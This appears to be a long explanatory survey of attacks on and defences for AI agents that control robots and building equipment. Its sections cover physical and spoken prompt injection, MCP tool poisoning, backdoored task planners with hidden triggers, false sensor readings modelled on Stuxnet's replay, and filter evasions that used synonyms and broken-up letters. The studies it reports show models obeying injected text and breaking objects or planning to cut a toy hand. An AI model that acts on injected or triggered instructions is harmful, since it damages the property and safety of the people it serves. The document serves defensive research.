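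An attack almost never succeeded unless the model mentioned the note in its reasoning, but models often mentioned a note and still followed the user's request. The models differed in how often they considered the note and how often they obeyed it. Notes that claimed authority or forbade using the correct basket worked on all three models.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80 per cent in physical tests with printed text. The attack worked from different viewing angles, but the text had to be larger at greater distances.

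Some misleading signs and labels contain no instruction, so a filter that looks only for commands would miss them. A notice declaring a littered roof safe, for example, is a false statement that might fool a human pilot too. A false label can make a model misidentify an object. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of such labels in household robotics, cites an average drop in accuracy of 26 percentage points across 99 vision-language models.

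An attack on a camera may not need words. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a printed pattern that took control of a real robot arm while it was moving a slice of bread to a basket. When the pattern was in view, the arm moved to a position the attacker had chosen and stayed there. When the researchers removed the pattern, the arm resumed its task. This is an attack on image processing, not a prompt injection, so masking text in the image would not stop it.

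Speech can also carry an injection. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that normally went to whichever zone a label or spoken message named. Dorzhiev made synthetic recordings of three messages that contained an instruction to go to a different zone, then transcribed them with the speech-recognition program Whisper. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two of the messages redirected the robot in all 30 runs, and the third did so in 29 and timed out in the other. The third message worked even though transcription had removed the formatting that made it resemble a system instruction.

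These rates probably overstate the danger to a robot that is carrying out its owner's request. Dorzhiev's robot took its commands from labels and speech, so it had no separate request to compare with the new message. Whisper transcribed each recording only once, so the repeated runs do not test the effect of background noise. In another experiment, false readings from a distance sensor made the robot turn or stop in all 90 runs. That attack contained no instruction, and it required access to the robot's internal network, which would also have let the attacker drive the wheels directly.

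### Household robots, alone and in teams

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) compares direct and indirect injection in a simulated kitchen. GPT-4o-mini controlled the robots for up to 30 steps per run. In the main task, a robot had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge, while the attacker tried to make it break a mug and an egg.

For direct injection, the researchers added the attacker's text to the task. For indirect injection, they added it to the robot's list of observations, as if the robot had read a notice on the counter through its camera. The simulated robot had no text recognition, so the results don't account for reading errors and are likely to be higher than they would be in a real kitchen.

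Each cell in the table covers five runs. The percentage is the average share of the attacker's actions that the robot completed, and the count is the number of runs in which it also put all the food in the fridge. Without an attack, it finished the task in 7 of 10 runs.

| Form of the attacker's text | Indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain order | 20%, 4 of 5 | 50%, 3 of 5 |
| False claim of authority | 50%, 0 of 5 | 50%, 0 of 5 |
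| False warning of contamination | 70%, 2 of 5 | 60%, 0 of 5 |
| False report of a broken fridge | 20%, 0 of 5 | 0%, 0 of 5 |
| Order formatted like robot commands | 70%, 2 of 5 | 60%, 1 of 5 |

A plain order in the observations had little effect, which suggests that the model partly distinguished observations from instructions. A false warning or a command-like format largely removed this protection. The false report about the fridge was instead meant to get the robot to put the food in the bin. The robot rarely did so, but it delivered no food to the fridge in any of the ten runs, so an attacker can stop a robot from completing its task without getting it to obey.

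Longer sequences of actions were harder to induce indirectly. The researchers also tried to make the robot pick up a knife, open a microwave, put the knife inside and close the door. With indirect injection, the robot completed an average of 15 per cent of these steps across three of the forms, compared with 63 per cent of the two-step breaking task. With direct injection, it completed between 35 and 60 per cent of the four steps. Direct injection worked better because the system's planner reads the task but not the observations, so directly injected text can become part of the plan.

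In 44 of the 80 single-robot runs in this comparison, the robot carried out at least part of the attacker's goal and failed its own task. In another 10, it carried out at least part of the attacker's goal but still completed its own task. A monitor that checks only whether the robot has finished its job would miss those 10 cases. The damage can also be permanent. In another task, which required the mug, the robot broke it before using it in 19 of 20 runs.

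When two robots, Alice and Bob, worked together, a single call to the model chose actions for both. Injecting the false warning into Alice's observations made Bob carry out at least one of the attacker's actions in all five runs, although Bob's own observations contained no malicious text. Alice mostly kept working. When the researchers injected the warning into Bob's observations instead, Alice never carried out the attacker's actions. With three robots, an injection into the first robot's observations spread to each of the others in three of five runs, while an injection into the last robot's observations spread to neither of the others.

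This may be because the model tended to give extra jobs to robots later in the list. When both robots received the warning as an observation, Bob averaged 7.2 of the attacker's actions and Alice 2.4. Nagaraja and colleagues also attribute the result to the order of the robots in the prompt, but they argue that the model has already chosen Alice's action before it reaches Bob's observations. That explanation is less simple and does not fit a single call, because a model processes the whole prompt before it starts its answer. Either way, someone who investigates only the robot that broke the mug may find nothing wrong with the text it received.

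### Filters, training and separation of sources

Defences against injection try to remove malicious text before the model processes it, train the model to resist it, or limit what untrusted text can influence. Malicious tool descriptions and false entries in an agent's memory need separate defences.

Dorzhiev's filter has two stages. Fixed rules search the incoming text for suspicious words and formats, and a small language model classifies the doubtful cases. The filter blocked all the known attacks and let 20 harmless commands through. Dorzhiev then disguised the attacks in 19 ways and tried each 30 times. In 58 of these 570 runs (10.2 per cent), the attack got through and redirected the robot.

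This average understates the weakness, because an attacker who can try several versions will keep the one that works. All 58 successes came from two disguises. One replaced the usual words with synonyms and succeeded 30 times out of 30, and the other broke up the letters of the command and succeeded 28 times. The second stage, a judging model, never received either disguise because the rules had passed both as clean. Neither disguise required the expensive equipment or months of preparation that Nassi and colleagues assumed an attacker would need against their stronger combination of defences.

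The filter may also block legitimate requests. One of its most effective rules rejects any message that names both zones. All 20 harmless test commands named a single zone, so the test did not cover ordinary requests to carry something from one zone to the other.

The results for model training are just as uneven. Dorzhiev also tested five models without the filter, using 100 runs for each type of attack. The table shows how often the robot went to the attacker's zone.

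| Model | Open request to ignore earlier instructions | Text laid out as a system message | Text with imitation instruction markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two models resisted the open request every time but never resisted the other two forms. Dorzhiev suggests that their training had taught them to reject familiar phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but did not test this explanation. Size gave no protection, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed every attack. Newer, stronger models may resist better, but resisting one wording is poor evidence that a model will resist another.

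Samarakoon and colleagues tried three simple defences against their printed notes: an instruction to ignore text in the scene, a second model call to check the plan against the user's request, and software that masked text in the image. All three substantially reduced the attacks' success, though by different amounts on different models. Ignoring or masking text does no harm when a robot is sorting plastic fruit, but it could prevent a hospital robot from reading a medicine label.

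Separation can also limit which parts of a system receive the attacker's text. Nagaraja and colleagues gave Alice and Bob separate model calls, so Bob's call no longer included Alice's observations. In a new set of runs, the false warning to Alice spread to Bob in three of five runs with a shared call and in none of five with separate calls. Alice still followed the attacker's text in her own observations. The sample is very small. Even if the warning spread 45 per cent of the time with separate calls, five runs would show no cases about one time in 20.

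The researchers then adapted the attack to this defence. Eleven reworded versions failed to make Bob break anything, although several changed the plan that the robots shared. A twelfth presented the damage as a way to protect the food that Bob was carrying. This version entered the robots' shared memory in all five of its runs and influenced Bob's stated reasons in four. In one run, Bob broke the egg after finishing his own task. Separate calls made the attack much harder, but one robot could still influence another through the shared memory.

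*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) separates trusted from untrusted sources outside the model. Before a robot starts, its operator approves a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, areas and times, and signs it cryptographically so that any change can be detected. Software labels each piece of information with its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, a camera or a retrieved document. Normally, only an operator or supervisor can set important details such as the destination. The robot can read a sign through its camera, but the sign's text cannot change the mission.

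The language model still proposes each action, and the robot carries out action a in state s at time t only if

a ∈ Π(s, t) and S(s, a) = 1

Here Π(s, t) is the set of actions that the signed mission allows at that moment, and S(s, a) equals 1 if a separate safety check accepts the action. Both tests are necessary because an action can be safe and still unauthorised. For example, a robot may have orders to take medicine to Station 101 when its camera picks up a notice redirecting deliveries to Station 103. The route to Station 103 may be safe, but the mission does not permit a delivery there.

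In 240 attack trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, including attacks that adapted over repeated attempts, the models followed the injected change 109 times. The authorisation check rejected all 109 resulting actions. It is encouraging that the check does not depend on recognising the attacker's wording, but the perfect score follows largely from the design, because the attacks tried to make the robot depart from its mission and the check compared each action with that mission. The trials used no robot or simulator.

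Such a check cannot stop a harmful action that the mission allows, so a vague mission gives little protection. It also cannot verify the notice about Station 101. If the station has closed, the robot needs a new signed mission before it can deliver the medicine anywhere else. If the notice is false, an attacker may still have delayed the delivery.

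## Compromised tools, servers and models

A tool is compromised when an attacker has altered its description, its code or the results it returns, or has written it to mislead from the start. In the calendar attack on Gemini, by contrast, every tool worked as designed, and the attacker's instruction was in an event's title. Deleting the invitation ends that attack, but a compromised tool may keep returning false results no matter which documents are deleted.

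The table separates four forms of compromise. One tool can combine several of them.

| Form | What the agent receives | What the device does | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a description | A tool list with an attacker's instruction in one entry | Carries out a valid but unwanted command, often sent through an honest tool | Reading the full description, and comparing each tool call with the user's request |
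| Change after approval | A familiar tool name, sometimes with new wording | Works normally at first, then differently | Comparing the current description and code with the approved copy |
| False readings | A plausible value in the right format | Obeys a command that its real condition does not call for | A sensor that reaches the agent by another route |
| False report of an action | A confirmation | Nothing, or something else | Measuring the physical result |

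### How an unused tool can influence an agent

When an agent's software connects to an MCP server, it adds the server's whole tool list to the model's input, including descriptions of tools the model never calls. Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in that list.

Suppose a homeowner connects a weather tool to an agent that also controls the heating, and the weather tool's description contains an instruction to add five degrees to every setpoint. When the homeowner asks for 21 °C, the model may set the heating to 26 °C through the uncompromised heating tool. The weather tool never runs, so its log is empty, and the heating tool's log shows an ordinary write.

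*Jumping the line*, a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates the mechanism with computer commands. The company wrote a tool description that falsely claimed the user's operating system required a certain prefix before every command. The prefix gave everyone on the machine access to the user's files. The models and applications the company tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix when they used other tools.

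MCP's safety principles call for the user's consent before a tool runs, but by then the tool's description is already in the model's context. The user may still be asked to approve the altered command. Trail of Bits argues that this approval is weak protection, because people often use AI assistants for tasks they know little about and may not spot a harmful addition. A homeowner would probably question a setting of 26 °C, but a wrong object number in a building's control system is much harder to notice.

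### Seven applications and four poisoned tools

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven MCP clients, the applications that connect a model to MCP servers. They ran the tests in November 2025 with four poisoned tools:

- An addition tool, whose description instructed the model to read secret files and pass their contents along in an extra parameter.
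- A logging tool that claimed priority over all other servers, so that it could record every request and tool call.
- An account-balance tool that instructed the model to show a link to an attacker's website, with the account number in the address.
- A configuration tool that instructed the model to download and run a script.

"Safe" means that the client prevented the attack, "partial" that the attack ran with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" that it succeeded undetected.

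| Client | Secret files | Logging | Deceptive link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

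No client was safe against all four attacks. Huang and colleagues recommend Claude Desktop and Cline, and give Claude Desktop an attack success rate of 0 per cent. That figure leaves out a partial result, in which the logging tool did not run automatically but the model could still call it if prompted. Their recommendation of Cline is harder to reconcile with its unsafe result. Cline ran the remote script when explicitly told to, unless the web address looked suspicious. Cursor also needed an explicit instruction, so the script test measured how these two clients responded to explicit instructions as well as to a hidden description.

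The clients did not all run the same model, although the researchers present Gemini CLI as the only exception. Their list of versions shows Cursor on its default mix of models and Langflow on Claude Opus 4, while most of the others ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cursor's four failures may therefore be partly due to its models. Several safe results came from the model refusing rather than from a check in the client. Five clients did not scan tool descriptions, and the other two did so only partly. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the attack could not produce a clickable link.

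The paper gives one rating per combination and no success rates over repeated runs. The products have also changed since they were tested. None of the tests involved a physical device, and models may be less likely to refuse a poisoned heating command than a request to read a password file.

Poisoned descriptions also occur outside the laboratory. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5 per cent of them. They also cite a test of 20 agents against 1,312 malicious cases, in which attacks succeeded up to 72.8 per cent of the time and every model refused fewer than 3 per cent of the cases.

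### Tools that change after approval

A tool can become harmful after someone has carefully inspected and approved it. Security researchers call this a "rug pull". For example, a thermostat tool might work correctly all autumn, then, under the same name, start setting the temperature in an empty house to 5 °C in January.

How to detect the change depends on what the attacker altered. If the attacker changed the description, the client can compare it with the approved wording and alert the user, as Trail of Bits recommends. If the attacker changed only the code, the description still matches, so someone has to compare the program itself. That is possible for a program on the owner's computer but usually not for a server that another company runs.

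A third possibility is that the tool contains harmful code from the start, which stays inactive until a certain date or until a certain condition is met. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain why approval checks are not enough. A registry, the catalogue from which people install tools, can examine only a tool's description, declared interface and expected behaviour. The harmful behaviour appears later, when the tool runs, and only the application that runs the agent can observe it.

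### False readings and false confirmations

An agent that controls equipment can reason correctly from a false reading and still send a harmful command. Suppose a tool reports 15 °C in a room that is actually 21 °C, and the agent raises the setpoint from 21 to 24 °C to make the room comfortable. The tool's result contains no instruction for a filter to find, the agent's call is valid, and the model's explanation makes sense.

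The physical effect depends on where the false value enters. If an attacker controls only the agent's MCP server, the room's own controller still receives the true temperature, so it heats the room to 24 °C and stops. If the false value enters at the controller, the heating may never stop. With a setpoint of 21 °C and a constant reading of 15 °C, the error stays at 6 °C however hot the room becomes. At the earlier gain of 20 percentage points per degree, the proportional term alone is 120 percentage points, so the valve opens fully and stays open.

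A compromised tool can also return a false confirmation. When an agent asks it to lock a door, the tool may report that the door is locked without sending a command to the lock. The result looks like an ordinary fault, such as a jammed bolt, but an attacker may also falsify the follow-up check. *BACnet MCP Server*, for instance, offers its read and write tools in one package. If someone compromised such a server, reading a value back through it would not show whether the write had worked.

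### Stuxnet's replayed readings

The best-documented precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that targeted the controllers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's operators and alarms depended on reported readings, as an agent does, although Stuxnet involved no language model. According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), part of Stuxnet's purpose was to hide its changes to the controllers from the operators.

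The plant enriched uranium in centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders, arranged in groups of 164 called cascades. According to Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, an early version of Stuxnet took over the controllers of the system that protected the cascades from excess pressure. The attack worked as follows:

1. The malicious code waited until the plant was running steadily, which could take about 30 days.
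2. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values.
3. It replayed these values in a loop to the plant's own control program, and through it to the alarms and the operators' screens.
4. It closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but could not leave, and the pressure rose.

The plant's control program kept running, but its commands no longer reached the valves. Separate pressure controllers should still have opened the exhaust valves. Langner believes, though he is not certain, that the malicious code changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure registered as normal.

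*Stuxnet 0.5*, a separate analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, also found the recording, which consisted of 21 snapshots taken one second apart. Its stage-by-stage figures show that the code was written to close the valves of 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade.

A later version of Stuxnet raised the centrifuges' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. On its next run, about a month later, it slowed them to 120 and brought them back up. It suspended the normal control program during the attack, so the controller's memory kept the last speed from before the attack, and any screen that read this memory would have shown normal operation. This version did not use the replay, although many accounts say it did. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about the software.

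When Stuxnet slowed the centrifuges, staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection. The sound would have been useful evidence because it did not pass through the infected controller. The amount of damage Stuxnet did is uncertain because nobody has published how many controllers it infected.

A check could detect a replay in two ways. The replayed values repeat exactly every 21 seconds, whereas real measurements usually contain small random variations. The replayed values also do not respond to events, so if an operator deliberately changes a valve's position and the pressure reading continues as before, something is wrong with the reading or the valve.

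### A valve, a pump and a flow meter

Readings from different instruments can also expose a false value, because physical laws connect them. Suppose an agent receives three readings from a heating loop: the valve is open, the pump is drawing power, and the flow meter shows zero. In a healthy loop these cannot all be right:

valve open + pump turning + no blockage → flow greater than zero

The amount of power helps to narrow down the fault. While water is flowing, the pump's electrical power is roughly

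P = Δp · Q / η

where Δp is the pressure that the pump adds, Q is the flow and η is the pump's efficiency. For illustration, take a pressure of 50,000 pascals, a flow of 0.002 cubic metres per second (two litres) and an efficiency of 50 per cent. The pump then draws 50,000 × 0.002 / 0.5 = 200 watts. If the valve is shut, the pump still uses power to churn the water inside it, though a common centrifugal pump usually draws less than in normal running. A power reading above zero is therefore not enough to show that water is moving.

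| Possible explanation | Reported pump power | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The valve is really shut | Usually well below 200 W | The pipe beyond the valve cools |
| The flow reading is false | About 200 W | The radiators stay warm |
| The pump is off and its power reading is false | Any value | The pump adds no pressure |
| Something else blocks the pipe | Usually well below 200 W | The valve is open, but the radiators cool |

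The check reveals a contradiction but not its cause, since a stuck valve and a falsified valve report look the same. An attacker can also defeat it by recording all three values during normal running and replaying them, since an open valve, 200 watts and two litres per second are consistent with each other. Stuxnet's recorded values were consistent in this way because they all came from the same 21 seconds. A cross-check helps against such an attacker only if at least one reading reaches the agent by a route the attacker does not control.

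### Hidden triggers in models that plan robot tasks

Even if none of the tools are compromised, the model itself may be. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. In *MuTRAP*, a study from Binghamton University, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) built backdoors into models that plan household tasks for robots.

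Many robots send their tasks to a large general-purpose model on a central server. A developer can adapt that model to one kind of work by training a "soft prompt", a small set of numerical vectors that the software places before each task. The central model stays unchanged. In the study, the attacker cannot touch the central model but either supplies the training data for the soft prompt or controls its training. The training adjusts the soft prompt P to minimise the average of

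L(F(P ⊕ x), y) + L(F(P ⊕ x ⊕ τ), y*)

Here F is the central model, x is a task such as "make coffee", τ is the trigger, y is the correct plan and y* is the attacker's plan. The symbol ⊕ joins two pieces of input, and L measures how far the model's plan is from the target plan. Minimising the sum trains the model to produce correct plans for ordinary tasks and the attacker's plan when the trigger is present.

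The researchers tested seven open models, the largest with about eight billion parameters, and gave each two triggers. When the task contained a trigger, the plans included 97.3 to 100 per cent of the attacker's steps on average. Without a trigger, the harmful steps were absent at least 99.4 per cent of the time. Five of the models also planned six ordinary tasks in a simulated home, and their average success rates were slightly higher with the backdoor than without it. Testing the robot on everyday work would therefore not have revealed the backdoor.

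In another experiment, Al Nahian and colleagues planted 20 triggers at once in the smallest model. The least reliable worked 98.1 per cent of the time, so finding and blocking one trigger would leave 19 others. They also ran a triggered plan on a real robot arm with a toy knife and a toy hand. The task was to serve an apple, but the plan ended with the robot cutting the hand.

The attacker needs access to the model's training and must later get the trigger into a task, which is much harder than sending a calendar invitation. But the trigger can be a meaningless word, so a filter that searches for instructions is unlikely to catch it. The study covered only household tasks and no proprietary models.

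### A second model that checks the plan

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, proposes a defence that examines the plan instead of the input. The software first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. A separate, trusted model then judges the planned actions one at a time, using the earlier actions and the current state of the objects. If it classifies an action as malicious, the robot stops. If not, another call to the model works out how the action would change the room, and the judge moves on to the next action.

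Tracking the state matters because harmful steps can be far apart. Pouring bleach into a cup, moving the cup to a table and later serving coffee in it may each seem harmless alone. To test the judges, the researchers inserted 91 kinds of harmful behaviour into 750 ordinary household plans, with some of it scattered among harmless steps.

The table compares judging the whole plan at once with judging it step by step. Recall is the share of malicious plans the judge caught. Precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

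| Judge | Recall, whole plan | Recall, step by step | Precision, whole plan | Precision, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With these three models, checking plans step by step caught no more attacks than judging them whole, and it raised more false alarms. The models sometimes flagged a robot for merely walking towards a bin. Step-by-step checks substantially improved the results of three weaker judges. When judging whole plans, Llama 3.3 70B had caught 78.7 per cent of the malicious ones, Mixtral 8x22B 53.2 per cent and Phi-4 50.7 per cent. Malicious plans are rare in real homes, so a larger share of alarms would be false there than in this test.

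Altaweel and colleagues did not test the defence on planners with hidden triggers, although a plan to cut a hand should be among the easier ones to catch. The judge also depends on an accurate description of the room. If a compromised tool reports that a cup of bleach contains water, the judge has no basis for rejecting a plan that uses it. The judge also gets no information about what actually happened after each step, because the updated state comes from the model's prediction and not from a sensor.

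### Where each defence has to sit

Rostamzadeh and colleagues divide MCP systems into six layers: the model, the application that runs the agent, the client software, the server, the network and the registry. For each attack, they look for the earliest layer that has enough information and authority to prevent it, and for a fallback that can limit the damage. This approach places the cases above roughly as follows.

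| Compromise | Earliest useful place | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | Registry, before anyone installs the tool | Client, by scanning descriptions |
| Change after approval | Registry, when it accepts an update | Application, while the tool runs |
| Messages altered in transit | Network, by verifying each message | Client, by rejecting implausible results |
| Hidden trigger | Training of the model or soft prompt | Application, by checking each plan |
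| False reading or confirmation | Server, by protecting the tool's code | A separate sensor |

Existing products cover these places unevenly. The paper compares 13 defences with 49 attacks, based on the defences' design rather than on tests. Eleven of the 13 address tool poisoning, but only one addresses an attacker who intercepts messages on the network. The comparison omits falsified data and replayed messages, although the paper defines both. All six layers are software, and the thermometer and the valve lie outside them, so a check on the physical facts has to come from outside MCP.

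The most familiar safeguard is signing. A publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to a tool, and the client uses it to confirm who released the tool and that nobody has altered it since. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, recommends signed packages or tool definitions where feasible, and notes that abuse forced older software registries to adopt similar measures. But a signature does not show that a tool's description is harmless or that its readings are true. Signing also fails if an attacker steals the publisher's credentials, as when the later version of Stuxnet used stolen certificates to pass as legitimate driver software.

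Pinning a version means using only the exact copy that someone approved. This blocks harmful updates, but it also delays security fixes until someone approves them. Pinning does not protect against code that was already harmful when it was approved, including code that waits before acting. For a remote server, the client can pin the description, but the server's owner can still change the program behind it.

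An allow-list limits the agent to approved servers and tools, which keeps the descriptions of unapproved tools out of the text the model reads. Removing unused servers reduces the risk further. An allow-list does not help if an approved tool is compromised. In the heating example, both the weather tool and the heating tool could be on the list.

Independent sensors can catch a false reading or confirmation, whether an attack or an ordinary fault caused it. Two thermometers that report through the same compromised server are not independent, because the server can falsify both readings. A sensor may also detect the problem only after the equipment has moved, and it covers only what it measures. For example, a contact sensor on a door frame can show that the door is closed, but not whether the bolt has locked.

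## Acting on an outdated or altered record of the world

A sensor reading can be correct when an agent receives it and wrong by the time a valve moves. Stale state is a record that was once correct but no longer holds when the agent acts on it, unlike a falsified live reading, which was never correct.

People use "bad memory" for several faults that need different repairs.

| Failure | What happened | Device example | Main repair |
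|---|---|---|---|
| Aged reading | The quantity changed after the sensor measured it | The agent keeps filling a tank because it was half full an hour ago | Read the sensor again before acting |
| Fact never updated | A lasting fact changed, but the stored copy did not | The agent's notes put the nursery in the back bedroom, but the family moved the cot in March | Revise old entries when news arrives |
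| Lost instruction | Software shortened the conversation and dropped a rule | "Don't open the skylight without asking me" disappears from the model's input | Store rules apart from the conversation |
| Planted record | An attacker got a false fact or an instruction into storage | The agent saves 10 °C as the owner's usual bedroom temperature after reading a malicious web page | Record where each entry came from, and limit what can write to memory |

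Old readings and outdated facts are both stale state. A lost instruction still applies, but the model no longer receives it. A planted record is poisoned memory and may never have been true or authorised.

### How old a reading can be

A reading stays useful for longer if the quantity changes slowly and is far from any limit. For a quantity that is rising towards a limit:

longest safe age = (limit − reading) / fastest rate of change − time needed to act

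Suppose a tank is 80 per cent full and overflows at 95 per cent. The level rises by at most 1.5 percentage points a minute, and the inlet valve takes one minute to close. The longest safe age is

(95 − 80) / 1.5 − 1 = 9 minutes

The water could reach the limit ten minutes after the measurement, and the valve takes one minute to close. The agent must therefore send the close command within nine minutes of the measurement, unless a newer reading shows that there is more time.

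The calculation has to use the fastest possible rate, not the usual one. If the level normally rises by 0.5 points a minute, using that figure would give 29 minutes. If water entered at the full rate, the tank would have been overflowing for 19 minutes by then.

Measurement error and the agent's delay shorten the time further. If the sensor can be wrong by two percentage points, the true level may be 82 per cent, which leaves 7 minutes 40 seconds. GPT-5.1 averaged 79 seconds for an explicit command in *SimuHome*, and subtracting that delay leaves 6 minutes 21 seconds.

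The result can also be negative. When the tank is 94 per cent full, it could overflow in 40 seconds, but the valve needs 60. Even a new reading would come too late, so something faster than the agent has to protect the tank.

A reading's age is the time since it was measured, not the time since the agent received it. A server may return a reading it saved several minutes earlier, so a tool should report the time of measurement along with the value.

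Language models are poor at judging when information is too old. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) introduced TicToc, a test in which time passes between a user's messages and the agent must decide whether to call a tool again. The 18 models tested often failed to account for the elapsed time, either relying on old results or repeating calls unnecessarily. According to *AgentTime* (2026), agents still fail TicToc even when they receive timestamps. Ordinary software can compare a reading's age with a fixed limit, so there is little reason to leave that decision to the model.

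Newer agents still have trouble with timing. *Words to World* (2026) tested agents on *SimuHome* tasks, 15 of which had timing requirements. Claude Code, running the model Opus 5, met all the timing requirements on 10 of those tasks, while OpenAI's Codex did so on 8 with each of two models. With so few tasks, the gap between these agents means little, but all of them failed at least a third.

### Between checking and acting

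Even a fresh reading can become outdated in the short gap before the agent acts on it. Suppose an agent checks that a loading bay is empty and then closes its roller door. If a driver walks in after the check but before the agent closes the door, the command is wrong even though the check was correct. Computer security specialists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The change can happen by chance, or an attacker can wait for the check and then cause the change.

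Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this problem in agents that handle banking, messages, travel and office work. They took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test suite, and removed the prompt-injection tasks and those that needed only one tool call, which left 66. In 56 of these, an early call read something that could change before a later call relied on it.

Lilienthal and Hong considered attacks in which someone alters a resource after an agent checks it but before the agent uses it, for example by swapping a configuration file the agent has approved. They counted the opportunities for such attacks and timed the gaps between check and use, but did not stage attacks. They tested three defences on an agent running GPT-4o.

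| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request | A model rewords the request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring tool calls | Software looks for pairs of calls that a model has labelled risky, and halts the second call | It detected 25% of vulnerable cases in the reference plans and 14% in the agent's own plans |
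| Fusing tools | The check and the action run as one operation, with no model step in between | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent. The 12 per cent is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 original plans were vulnerable. It may count only the cases that the monitor detected, since 14 per cent of 55 is about eight, which is 12 per cent of 66. If so, the true share was much higher before and after.

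Fusing tools worked best, but it helps less with machinery than with files. A program can replace a file almost instantly, while a roller door might take 15 seconds to close. Fusing tools shortens the gap between checking the doorway and starting the door, but it does not protect a driver who walks under the door five seconds later. Protecting the driver requires a sensor that keeps checking the doorway while the door moves.

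### Rejecting every change, or testing the condition that matters

One common safeguard gives each record a version number that goes up with every edit. The software accepts a command only if the number has not changed since the agent read the record.

Suppose an agent is about to start a pump, and version 17 of the pump's record lists its inspection result as "passed". If a technician then adds a note about the paintwork, the record moves to version 18, but the pump is still fit to run. If the technician instead changes the inspection result to "failed", the record also moves to version 18, and starting the pump is now unsafe. A version check blocks the command in both cases because the record has changed. A condition check blocks only the unsafe start because it tests whether the inspection result is still "passed".

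*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared these safeguards on 16 operations in computing systems, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. In the main test, another program changed the data after the agent read it but before the agent issued its command. Only some of these changes made the command unsafe.

| Safeguard | Harmless changes that blocked the command | Unsafe commands carried out | Tasks completed safely |
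|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Block after any change in the system | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Block if the record's version has changed | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block if a required condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The first column covers only harmless changes, and the other two cover all the trials. The percentages depend on the mix of changes the researchers chose, so they do not predict how often each outcome would occur elsewhere.

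The condition check did better because most edits to a record don't affect whether a given command is safe. A pump's record in a building might change with every new pressure reading, so a version check could block nearly every command, and staff might then switch the check off.

The condition check works only if someone has listed the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that were missing from their lists, including an expired approval, and the condition check let the unsafe command through every time. The version check stopped the three that changed the record itself, but missed the two that involved information stored elsewhere. Using both checks may therefore be worthwhile for a rare and dangerous command, where an unnecessary block does little harm.

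The software, not the model, should supply the version number. When the model supplied it, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe commands. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one in its input in 43.7 per cent of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the check passed. When the software kept the number from the original reading, no unsafe command passed the check.

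Zheng and colleagues also tested having the software reread the record, without locking it, just before sending the command. When the other program always made its change between the rereading and the command, this check was no better than none. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2 per cent of the attempts were unsafe. Rereading therefore protects well against chance changes, but poorly against an attacker who can time the change.

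A blocked agent may also try again. Four small models repeated the unsafe command after 48.2 per cent of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 1.6 per cent when the message named the failed condition and gave its current value. Larger models may respond differently, but a specific error message adds almost no overhead.

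A database can lock a record while it checks the condition and writes the change, so nothing else can alter the record in between. The closest equivalent for a tank, whose water level can't be locked, is to have the controller test the condition as it moves the valve, with a safety margin like the one in the tank calculation.

### When a command arrives twice

A lost reply can also leave the agent with an outdated record. Suppose a thermostat is set to 19 °C and the agent sends "raise by 2 °C". The thermostat changes its setpoint to 21 °C, but its confirmation never arrives. The agent assumes the command failed and sends it again, which raises the setpoint to 23 °C.

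If the agent had sent "set to 21 °C" twice, the setpoint would still be 21 °C. Programmers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

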